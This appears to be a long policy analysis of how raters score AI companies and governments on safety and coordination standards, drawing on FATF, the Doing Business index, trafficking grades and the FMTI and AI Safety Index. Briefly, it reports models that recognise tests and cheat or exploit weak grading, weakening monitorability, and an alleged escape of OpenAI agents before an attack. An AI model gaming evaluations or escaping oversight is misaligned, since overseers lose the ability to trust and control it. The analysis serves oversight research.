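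The models in that study are now old, but the problem has taken a new form because recognizing a test is a capability. On a benchmark of situations that tempt models to cheat, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. But on tasks that were not obvious traps, Fable 5.2 seemed to exploit weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5, so its better score may come partly from spotting traps. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let developers monitor AI systems are weakening. Scores on a safety benchmark can therefore rise while models become harder to supervise.

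A rater can check how closely each benchmark follows capability across many models, and then credit companies for doing better than their model's capability predicts. Suppose the typical safety score is 30 plus half the capability score. Company A's model scores 80 on capability and 75 on safety, which beats the prediction by 5 points. Company B's model scores 50 on capability and 65 on safety, which beats it by 10. Company B has probably done more specifically for safety, although company A's model did better on the safety test. Users who want to know which model is safer need the original safety scores, so the scorecard needs to print those as well as the margins over prediction.

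### What the counter-measures cost

#### Unannounced checks

Gujarat's back-checks worked partly because nobody knew which readings the staff would repeat. Unannounced visits to an AI company could similarly show whether its monitoring was running on an ordinary day. If a company breaks a rule on one day in five, one random visit has a 20% chance of catching it, five independent visits have a 67% chance, and ten have an 89% chance.

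The company has to agree in advance to allow surprise visits, which are expensive and disruptive. Each visit also gives another group of people access to sensitive systems. Surprising the company doesn't stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested.

#### Rotating and secret indicators

If a company doesn't know which indicators will count, it cannot prepare only for those. Suppose a rater has 40 indicators and draws ten at random each year. A company that prepares for only ten of the 40 will pass an average of 2.5 of the ten drawn, assuming it fails every indicator it did not prepare for.

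But the draw makes scores depend partly on luck. A company that deserves to pass half of the 40 indicators would score below 40% or above 60% more than a quarter of the time. Rotation also makes it hard to tell whether a company has improved since last year. The rater can reduce both problems by keeping a fixed core of important indicators and rotating the rest.

Secrecy does greater harm. If the rater hides an indicator, the company cannot learn what to improve, or point out that the rater misread the evidence or chose a bad rule. Readers cannot check for bias. Secrecy can also defeat the purpose of rating companies on a coordination standard, since rivals can hardly coordinate on a rule they have not seen.

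The rater should therefore publish all the rules and keep secret only the details of a particular check, such as which records the auditor will sample or the exact tasks in a model test. After the check, the rater can publish those details too, so that the company can contest the result. The rater then has to write new test tasks, since companies could train their models on the old ones.

#### Outcome measures

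Rating companies on outcomes has the advantage that an impressive policy cannot undo an accident. But the heart surgery report cards used outcomes, and surgeons could still improve their results by choosing which patients to operate on. A rater therefore has to count outcomes across all of a company's models, and even then serious accidents are too rare to give a reliable ranking.

Outcomes are harder for a company to hide when outsiders record them. California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI notes that OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from the victim, Hugging Face. A rater could collect reports from victims and security researchers as well as from the companies. This would work for attacks on outsiders but miss failures that stay inside a company, and a company with more users would probably attract more reports.

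#### Penalties for contradiction

A rater can also take points away when a company's conduct contradicts its public claims. The California complaint, for example, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

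Such a penalty makes it riskier to describe safeguards that don't exist. Like a penalty for withdrawing a pledge, it also gives companies a reason to say less. Raters can limit this effect by asking every company the same direct questions. They also need to distinguish a false assurance from an honest forecast that turned out to be wrong, which is often difficult without internal documents. A company that discovers and corrects its own false statement should lose fewer points than one caught by a journalist or a court.

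### Actions that are hardest to stage

Scoring actions rules out the easiest kind of virtue-signalling, but not all of it. In most of these cases, the company or the surgeon could choose what the rater would see, and an action is harder to stage when someone else chooses.

Giving an outside tester a standing right to examine any model, whenever the tester chooses, and to publish the results is better evidence that a company keeps the standard than the company's own report on a model it selected. An agreement that lets an outsider stop a release is better still, because it can also prevent harm. Both are much harder to fake than one-off acts that a company can schedule for itself, such as publishing a policy, appointing a director or passing a known benchmark.

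Even an outsider's power over a company can be partly for show. The company might choose a friendly outsider, or make clear that anyone who uses the power will not be invited back. The best evidence that the power is real is a record of the outsider using it, for example by delaying a profitable release, and of the company complying and then giving the same outsider just as much access to its next model.

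## Rating countries

A government is often the outsider with the most power to stop a release. But governments compete too, and American labs would be unlikely to keep a pause for long if the US government believed that China's was letting Chinese labs continue. Rivals therefore need to know whether each government meets its own obligations under a coordination standard and makes its companies meet theirs.

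Governments are harder to rate than companies. Unlike a company, a government can rewrite the law, so obeying its own rules is weak evidence of restraint. Governments produce many of the figures a rater would want to use. They can refuse entry to foreign inspectors, and usually no court can overrule them. They also answer for companies they only partly control, since a ministry can fine a lab but cannot watch every training run. A new leader may also drop a predecessor's policies, as President Trump did in January 2025 when he revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI safety.

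### How the Financial Action Task Force rates countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the body that the G7 set up to fight money laundering, has worked on these problems for decades. Money laundering resembles the AI case because dirty money tends to move to wherever the checks are weakest. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the task force's 40 recommendations. FATF (2022) describes how it finds out whether they follow them, in what it calls mutual evaluations:

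1. Experts from several other governments study the country's laws and visit it.
2. They give 40 marks for technical compliance, meaning whether the country has the laws and institutions that the recommendations call for.
3. They give 11 separate marks for effectiveness, meaning whether the system gets results, such as convicting launderers and stopping criminals from hiding behind shell companies.
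4. After publication, the country reports on its progress, more often if it did badly.
5. The countries with the worst weaknesses go to a review group, which can put them on a public list.

The grey list, the best known, is for countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses under an action plan, and the blacklist is for the most serious cases. A country can qualify for review by failing 20 or more of the 40 technical marks, by failing three of six especially important ones, or by getting the lowest effectiveness mark on six of the 11 goals. It can also qualify by refusing to allow timely publication of its results, so a government gains little by hiding a bad report.

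The task force kept the two sets of marks separate instead of averaging them, which revealed a very large gap. The table gives the average share of passes among the 120 countries that had completed an evaluation by the end of 2021.

| Group | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the task force | 85% | 43% |
| Members of its regional partner bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 | 76% | 21% |

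The technical figure had been only 36% in 2012, so governments passed many of the laws the evaluators wanted. Results came much more slowly. About half of the countries (52%) had adequate laws on revealing who really owns a company, but only 9% enforced them effectively. FATF complained that many countries take a "tick box" approach.

Some countries also rushed to prepare for their evaluations. Evaluators expect each government to have assessed its own money-laundering risks. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two thirds had finished their assessment in the year before the inspectors came, and about a third of those had finished in the last six months. That left little time to act on what they had found.

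A good mark can quickly go out of date. In 2016 the evaluators failed the United States on company ownership, which shows that peers will sometimes criticize a powerful member. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and the task force raised the technical mark in March 2024. A year later the US Treasury exempted all domestic companies from the requirement.

#### What listing does

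By 2022 the task force had publicly identified more than 80 countries and territories with serious weaknesses, and more than 60 had made enough changes to leave the process. Some might have made those changes without being listed, but outside researchers have found signs that listing puts pressure on countries. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker than others to adopt laws against financing terrorism. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Matthew Collin and colleagues had earlier found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before.

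None of these studies measured whether criminals laundered less money. FATF reports that countries still recover only a tiny fraction of criminal proceeds.

An AI body could copy the separate marks and the follow-up fairly easily. The pressure would be harder to reproduce. The task force's list hurts a country when foreign banks become wary of it, and most countries need foreign banks more than those banks need them. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to a UN scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Other countries would find it very hard to isolate either. A rating could still give each some evidence about the other, if both trusted the inspectors.

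### What went wrong with Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business index shows what can happen when governments care a lot about a ranking. From 2003, it compared countries by how easy their rules made it to start a company, get a building permit, enforce a contract and so on, and it eventually covered 190 economies.

Governments openly set targets for their rank. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his officials to move Russia from 120th to 50th by 2015 and to 20th by 2018. Russia reached 28th in the last edition. India, whose government wanted a place in the top 50, climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Some of the reforms behind these gains surely helped businesses. But the bank collected its figures for India only in Delhi and Mumbai, so a government could gain places without changing anything for companies elsewhere.

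The index also relied mainly on local experts' accounts of what the rules required of a standard, imaginary company. In 2015 the economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the index's figures with what real companies said in surveys and found almost no correlation. Many companies got their permits much faster than the official procedure implied, presumably because officials bent the rules for them. The index could therefore record a reform that made little difference in practice.

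The bank suspended the index in August 2020 after finding irregularities in the data for four countries. Its corrections moved China from 78th to 85th in the 2018 edition. In the 2020 edition, they moved Saudi Arabia from 62nd to 63rd and Azerbaijan from 34th to 28th, and left the United Arab Emirates at 16th. WilmerHale, a law firm the bank hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that senior leaders had pressed staff to find ways of improving China's position while the bank was seeking more capital from its member governments. The bank ended the index that month. Kristalina Georgieva, who was the bank's chief executive when staff were pressed and had since become head of the IMF, denied acting improperly, and the IMF's board kept her on.

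The countries the bank rated included its own members, whose money it needed. An AI rating run by an intergovernmental body would have the same weakness. The body could reduce it by fixing the calculation before the data arrive, logging every later change and who requested it, and letting outsiders recompute the scores. The World Bank's replacement index, B-READY, scores rules separately from how well they work in practice, much as the task force does.

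### Whether conduct followed the trafficking grades

The US State Department has graded other governments on human trafficking every year since 2001. It puts each country in one of three tiers, and since 2004 it has also used a watch list for countries close to the lowest tier. Countries in the lowest tier can lose some American aid.

In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that a country became more likely to make trafficking a crime once the department included it in the report, and that countries on the watch list were also more likely to do so. They argue that a public comparison embarrasses governments and gives domestic campaigners something to use, apart from any threat to aid. This is some of the best evidence that a rating can change what a government does, though the United States doesn't choose countries for its watch list at random.

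They measured whether countries passed a law. It is much less certain whether conduct changed, partly because trafficking is hidden and nobody can count its victims well enough to compare one year with the next. The State Department counted about 15,000 prosecutions and 5,600 convictions worldwide in 2022. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labor in 2021, which is not quite the same thing as trafficking but gives an idea of the scale. Even with the grades, most offenders evidently still go unpunished.

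The grader also had its own interests. Reuters reported in 2015 that senior American officials had overruled the department's trafficking experts on 14 of 17 disputed grades. One of these grades was for Malaysia, which was then negotiating a trade agreement with the United States. If Washington or Beijing graded other countries on AI, its rivals would expect its interests to influence the grades too.

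The three cases suggest that a published rating can get governments to change their written rules, but a rater has to check separately whether they also change what they do. If both sides wrote a treaty on pausing into law and neither enforced it, a country that relied on the treaty would be worse off than if there were no treaty.

### What the AI country indices count

Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) sorts existing indices into those that rate how ready a country is to develop and use AI and those that rate how well it governs AI. None was built to rate coordination standards, so they shouldn't be faulted for doing it badly. But governments quote them, and a new rater will be tempted to borrow their indicators.

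| Index | Coverage | Strategies, rules and signatures | Enforcement or restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE Index 2025 | 40 countries, 43 indicators | 13 indicators | None |
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | 195 countries, 69 indicators | Two of six groups of indicators, mainly | No group of its own |
| Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 | 135 countries | Existing policies and laws | Evidence that governments carry them out, and of misuse by governments |

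#### The AGILE Index

*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists all 43 of its indicators. Thirteen cover whether a country has an AI strategy, an official body, principles, an impact assessment scheme, standards or laws, and how far it takes part in international efforts. The participation score is based partly on declarations such as those of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The other 30 indicators cover topics such as research output, public opinion and internet access. None of the 43 measures whether a government has enforced an AI rule against anyone.

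All 40 countries have published a strategy, so they all get full marks for having one and the indicator doesn't distinguish between them. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* similarly found that nearly all of its member countries have a strategy for using AI in government. For a general AI law, a country gets 100 points if the law is in force and 50 if there is only a public draft. South Korea got 50 for a law that had passed but not yet taken effect, the same score as a country whose draft might never pass.

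Some indicators would even favor a country that broke a pause over one that kept it, because countries earn points for their data centers, private investment in AI and the number of large AI systems they have developed. Countries also lose points for every AI incident in public databases, which helps those where journalists cannot report freely.

The latest edition puts China first and the United States second. The United States led the first edition with slightly over 70 points to China's 68.5, according to Asia News Network's *AI index ranking reflects China's strength in AI governance* (2024). Zeng and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the repeal of the American executive order, but their scoring rules still give the United States as an example of a country with a comprehensive AI law in force. The institutes behind the index are in Beijing, and Chinese national and city programs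 paid for the research. This gives outsiders a reason to recalculate the result, though it doesn't prove bias. Yi Zeng, who leads the project, also sat on the panel that graded companies for the AI Safety Index in July 2026.

A related Beijing index, the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), gives countries credit for having national AI safety institutes or networks. A country can keep that credit even as its institute loses influence. The United States still has an institute, but Tanner and colleagues point out that an executive order of June 2026 gives the institute's parent agency only a consultative role in the scheme for access to new models before release.

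#### Oxford Insights' readiness index

The current Government AI Readiness Index, which Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) produced for the British consultancy Oxford Insights, assesses how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. Two of its six groups of indicators, policy capacity and governance, deal mostly with strategies, principles, rules and international cooperation. The other four cover infrastructure, government use of AI, the wider AI industry, and resilience, which includes preparing for new risks.

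Australia and Egypt both score 100 for policy capacity, although Egypt scores under 50 for infrastructure. This suggests that a government can get the top score for policy capacity well before it has much AI to govern.

The United States ranks first and China eighth. Iida and colleagues think China's true position is probably higher, because its government discloses little and outsiders have limited access to data on how it uses AI. Adjusting upward for secrecy is sensible when estimating what a country is able to do, but secrecy should lower a country's rating on a coordination standard, because a rival deciding whether to keep its own pause cannot assume that a secretive government is complying more than it shows.

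Governments notice the ranking. When the index came out in December 2025, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation celebrated the country's rise in *+14 spots in a year* (2025), and a Saudi official told Arab News, in *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services*, that the kingdom's progress came from "a deliberate whole-of-government approach". Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* reported that the country rose 16 places, to 60th, in a year when it also passed an AI law and created an AI ministry. Nothing suggests that these governments cheated, and a law or a ministry may be useful.

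The December scores contained errors, and Oxford Insights replaced them in January. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported the original ranks, with China sixth and the Philippines 49th. The correction moved China to eighth and the Philippines to 43rd. Oxford Insights now asks countries to submit evidence for the next edition. This should catch some mistakes, but it will also help governments with large communications departments.

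#### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The third index, which covers AI and human rights, comes closest to the task force's method. Its second edition came out on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the center hired a local expert in each of 135 countries and now scores the existence of a policy separately from its implementation.

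The experts found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a policy was active. Of 215 recent AI-related policies and laws, 164 were not binding. The experts also found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 countries. Indexes rarely record such failures of restraint. But a budget or a public consultation can count as implementation, so even this index would not show whether a government had ever stopped a company from doing something.

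It gives the United States 53.34 points out of 100 and China 43.58, both far behind Norway's 74.66. Oxford Insights gives China 91.14 for governance. *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, adds another ranking. A reader could cite one index to argue that China governs AI better than almost any other country and another to argue that it does so worse than most of Europe.

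### Six indicators for a coordination score

A rater could start with the following six indicators of whether countries keep standards that depend on their rivals. The first concerns law and the other five concern conduct.

| Indicator | Evidence | How a government could game it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can a named authority order developers to stop training, using or releasing a dangerous model? | The text of the law, including its danger threshold | Set the threshold where no model will reach it |
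| 2. Has the government made one of its own leading developers stop or delay a model because of severe risks? | The order and its reasons, confirmed by the company | Act only against small, foreign or unpopular companies |
| 3. Do testers whom the developer did not choose examine the most capable models before release? | The testers' own record of models, dates and access | Sign agreements, then send the testers weaker models |
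| 4. Does the government share reports of serious incidents with other governments? | Confirmation from the recipients, compared with victims' accounts | Define "serious" narrowly, or make the incident a state secret |
| 5. Does it let foreign inspectors check large computing sites? | The inspectors' record of visits and refusals | Declare only some sites, or delay a visit until training has ended |
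| 6. Does it hold its own military and intelligence projects to the same limits? | A published rule, and audits by someone cleared to see secret work | Move the work to a contractor or exempt it |

Countries get no credit for signing international declarations. Tanner and colleagues report that in the summer of 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the United States and 34 others signed a statement in Washington on a pro-growth approach to AI. An indicator that counted declarations would reward both groups equally, even though the Washington statement was not about restraint.

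The rater should publish the six indicators separately instead of averaging them, so that an excellent law cannot make up for a failure to use it. Countries with no leading developer should get "not applicable" on the second indicator. Ranking all 195 countries would add very little, since a handful of governments have authority over nearly all the companies and computing that a pause would involve.

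#### Two of them applied to the United States, China and the EU

The table rates countries on the first two indicators as of early December 2026. The EU counts as one country because the European Commission holds the main powers over general-purpose models.

| | Power to stop a model | Use of it against a leading developer at home |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Partial | Pass, with reservations |
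| China | Partial | Not shown |
| EU | Partial | Not shown |

The United States has the weakest written rules of the three. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The government's testing agreements with the leading labs are also voluntary. But export controls have given the government real power. Within days of Anthropic releasing Fable 5 that June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute.

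That is a pass on the second indicator, because the order was costly to a leading American company. The government had recently quarreled with Anthropic over military use, but it also restricted OpenAI, which makes it less likely that it was only punishing Anthropic. The order is still doubtful evidence that Washington would keep an agreement with Beijing, because a government might have done the same just to keep a powerful technology away from foreigners. In the same month, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, so a company that set such limits on its own initiative could lose business.

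China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, require many services offered to the public to pass a security assessment and register before launch. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March of that year but could not open it to everyone until the end of August, which shows that Chinese regulators can hold back a leading company's product. But the assessments have mostly been about content, including politically sensitive content, and the regulators publish lists of approved services without explaining refusals. A rater cannot tell from this whether the regulators would stop a model because it was good at cyberattacks.

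The EU has the clearest legislation. Since August the Commission has been able to restrict the sale of a general-purpose model, although the EU has delayed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses by 16 months. In December the Commission was reported to be planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Restricting an American model would be real enforcement, but it would not hurt European developers and might bring them customers, so it would be little evidence of whether the EU would restrain a European company that was ahead of its competitors.

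All three get only partial credit for legal power because their strongest powers apply when a company sells a model, offers it to the public or sends it abroad. A pause at a danger threshold has to begin earlier, during training, when none of these powers clearly applies. China's 2023 rules exempt developers that don't offer their AI to the public there, some lawyers think the EU's law exempts research, and US export controls were not written to stop an American company from training a model at home.

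### Why company grades mislead about countries

Company scores are probably a poor measure of how well a country governs AI. The scores in the July AI Safety Index average 1.78 for the five American companies, 0.74 for the three Chinese ones and 0.33 for Europe, whose only entry is Mistral. Rating countries by these averages would rank the United States best at governing AI and the EU worst.

The Future of Life Institute noticed the "European dissonance" between the EU's leading role in regulation and Mistral's last place. The mismatch is partly due to timing, since the Index only covers evidence up to early June and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began in August. Much of what the Index rewards also goes beyond the minimum requirements set by law. Finally, one company is a very small sample of a continent. If Mistral moved its headquarters to California, Europe would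 have no score and the American average would fall to 1.54, even if no government changed a rule.

The Index's reviewers thought Chinese companies' marks largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership, so some of the credit for those marks belongs to the state. The reviewers called leaving everything to the government "complete passivity", which is a fair criticism of a company.

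For a coordination standard, though, passive companies could be an advantage. If the Chinese government agreed to a pause and Chinese companies reliably obeyed, the pause would hold there even if every company deserved a failing grade for initiative. A conscientious American lab can stop its own training but has no authority over other labs.

A rater can separate the two by crediting the government for what it requires by law and enforces, and the company for anything more. Changes over time help show how much the law contributed. If companies under a new law improve by 15 points while similar companies elsewhere improve by 10, the law probably accounts for about 5 points. This estimate would be rough because there are so few leading developers. Companies that sell worldwide may also follow the strictest law everywhere, which would hide part of its effect.

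## Whether published ratings change what companies do

Published grades often led governments to change their laws, but the evidence that they changed governments' conduct was weaker. The distinction between rules and conduct also matters for companies. The table lists four ways a rating can affect a company, from easiest to hardest to bring about.

| Effect | Example | What else could explain it |
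|---|---|---|
| The company answers the rater | It completes a survey on how it reports incidents | Its public relations staff had time |
| It discloses more | It publishes the reporting procedure it already had | A large customer asked to see it |
| It changes a policy | It promises to report serious incidents within 15 days | A new law requires this |
| It changes its conduct | It reports an incident that it would once have kept quiet | The victim was about to go public |

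A coordination standard works only if companies reach the last row. Disclosure can still help by showing rivals that a company is keeping the standard.

### What would show that the rating was the cause

A company that improves after a bad rating may have improved for other reasons, such as a new law or an accident. Its first score may also have been low partly because of bad luck. Suppose half of the variation in companies' scores comes from luck, such as which documents the scorers happened to find. A company that scores 20 points below average will then tend to score only about 10 below next time, even if it changes nothing.

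A better test compares rated companies with similar unrated ones, as two audits of face recognition did. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii that guessed people's gender from photographs. The systems made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published a second audit, which added systems from Amazon and Kairos. The three companies in the first audit had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error rate for this group was 31% and Kairos's was 23%, about as high as the other three companies' rates had been in the first audit.

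General progress in the technology can't easily explain the improvement, because Amazon and Kairos would have benefited from it too. Five companies are a small sample, but the audit probably caused much of the improvement, and the products changed, not just the policies. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used this study as a model for judging the effect of its own rating.

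Frontier AI has too few companies for the same design to work well, and raters already cover most of them. A rater could instead randomize the indicators. It might write 40 indicators, announce 20 chosen by lottery, and score all companies on all 40 a year later. If scores rose by 12 points on the announced indicators and 5 on the others, the announcement would probably account for about 7 points of the rise. This estimate would be too high if companies moved staff away from unannounced tasks, and too low if work on announced tasks also helped with unannounced ones. Hiding indicators has the drawbacks described earlier, so a rater might do this only once and publish the hidden half afterwards.

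### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

No AI rater seems to have run such an experiment, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index has published enough detail for rougher comparisons. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each for whether the company has disclosed a particular fact about its main model, such as how much computing power its training used or which outsiders tested it.

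| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Companies that sent a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | None; the researchers searched for the information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 14 of the 19 asked |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 7 of the 23 asked |

#### The rise in 2024

For the second edition, the researchers kept the same indicators but asked companies to report on each one. On average, each company disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators. Writer, a startup that sells AI to businesses, revealed that training its model had used 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the first model card for its model. OpenAI's only new disclosure was a clarification about detecting AI-generated content.

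This is good evidence that the index caused companies to disclose more, because they released the information in a process the researchers had started. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that the new information added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the average would have been about 44, still 7 points higher than in 2023. Some of those 7 points may have come from rating a different set of companies, or from documents the researchers had missed in their first search.

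It is less clear that the first edition's low scores shamed companies into disclosing more. The eight companies in both editions were only 1 point ahead of the six newcomers, and the gap should have been much larger if shame had worked. The comparison is imperfect because four of the six newcomers released their models' weights, and such companies tended to score higher. The newcomers had also agreed to take part after seeing how the first edition worked. Still, the small gap suggests that asking companies directly for information mattered more than having given them a bad score.

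The companies also remained secretive about information that was risky to disclose. Their scores for giving outsiders access to training data, which could invite copyright lawsuits, fell from 20% to 7%.

#### The fall in 2025

The average then dropped by 17 points. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the earlier progress had deteriorated. The table shows the nine companies scored in both years.

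| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| **Average of the nine** | – | **55** | **49** |

The average for these nine companies fell by only 6 points, so about two thirds of the drop in the overall average comes from the index covering different companies. The five that left after 2024 had averaged 63 points, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 22.

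Even the 6-point fall may not mean that companies became more secretive, because the researchers changed most of the questions. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revised and only 9 stayed the same. Many of the revised ones were stricter. In 2024, for instance, a company earned a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically targeted in the final stages of training.

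The researchers also changed how they collected information. They wrote the reports themselves for six companies that did not send one. Those six averaged 25 points, while the seven that wrote their own averaged 54. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which may account for part of Mistral's 37-point fall. But companies that decline to write a report also seem to be less open in general. On six indicators that anyone could check, such as whether the model's weights were public, the companies that sent no report averaged 3.5 points, and the others averaged 4.6.

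Some companies became less open, regardless of the scoring rules. OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it had trained on, and Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. A company can reverse its progress on openness by saying less about its next model.

The share of companies that sent a report when asked also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses. Yet the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

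The study of the White House commitments found very little public evidence that companies were protecting their model weights. Wan and colleagues later found that 8 of the 13 companies they assessed disclosed what they did to prevent theft of the weights, and credited their own index with prompting some of these disclosures.

#### Why the large developers cluster in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 31 and 46 in 2025, far behind the three leaders but well ahead of xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. If so, a published ranking may prompt the lowest-scoring companies to move toward the middle without giving any company a reason to go further.

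Other explanations are also plausible. Large developers have the staff to write detailed usage policies, which earn points, but copyright lawsuits and valuable trade secrets discourage them from describing their data and computing. All five also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, although the researchers know of no evidence that it coordinates what its members disclose. To test the first explanation, a rater could check whether companies near the bottom improve faster than companies in the middle, after allowing for luck.

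No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December. In October, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated the 2025 results as the latest. The next edition's trend will also be hard to interpret, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The researchers designed their data indicators to match the EU's template, so they expect scores to rise for reasons largely unrelated to the index.

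### The AI Safety Index over four editions

The AI Safety Index covers policies and conduct as well as disclosure. The table gives its overall grades, with the underlying scores in brackets.

| Company | November 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
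| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Most companies improved between the first two editions, but the institute also changed its indicators and some of its experts. Between December 2025 and July 2026, seven of the eight companies rated in both editions lost points, although Anthropic and OpenAI lost almost none. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped by 0.03.

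The grades are also noisy. DeepSeek's grade rose by 0.65 points and then fell by 0.55 within a year, though the company never published a safety framework. A change of half a point may reflect the experts or the evidence they received more than anything the company did.

The Index may have had an effect even though grades stayed flat. The experts may reasonably expect more of companies as their models become more dangerous, and the two indicators added in July could have lowered some scores. Companies might also have done worse without the Index. But nothing in the grades suggests that it has produced steady improvement.

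#### Survey answers

Three of seven companies answered the institute's survey in July 2025, five of eight in December, and five of nine in July 2026. After the December edition, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said the industry had begun to take the Index more seriously (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). He pointed out that four of the five American companies now answered the survey, all but Meta. Four of the five also answered in July 2026, but Meta had joined and xAI had dropped out.

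Tegmark said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without a response, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. A rating puts little pressure on a company that is willing to accept an F.

Meta's score rose by 0.22 points in the first edition for which it answered the institute's questions. Part of the increase may come from Meta telling the institute more, because answering is itself an indicator and the answers gave the experts details of a whistleblowing policy that Meta had not published. The experts also credited Meta with running more evaluations, which would be a change in conduct unless Meta only disclosed more of the evaluations it was already running.

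#### Policies published after criticism

In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full, and it did so after journalists exposed restrictive agreements with departing staff. A year later Anthropic had published its policy too. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details through the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. Tegmark cited Google's greater openness about its policy as an example of progress.

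The Index may have contributed to this, but companies also faced other pressure. Whistleblower groups had been asking them to publish their policies, and California's SB 53, which includes protections for employees who report catastrophic risks, took effect in January 2026.

Good policies also did not always lead to good treatment of whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute reports that the experts judged the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud to be inconsistent with their policies.

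Safety frameworks improved in a similar way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller versions, but the institute itself links the timing to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. A comparison between indicators in the Index supports that explanation. Companies made progress on frameworks, which the laws cover, but none ran a human uplift trial on its flagship model, and no law clearly requires such trials.

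#### Pledges weakened at little cost

In the same period, four leading companies weakened their pledges to pause, and their grades barely changed. Anthropic withdrew its unilateral pledge between the December and July editions, and its score fell by 0.01.

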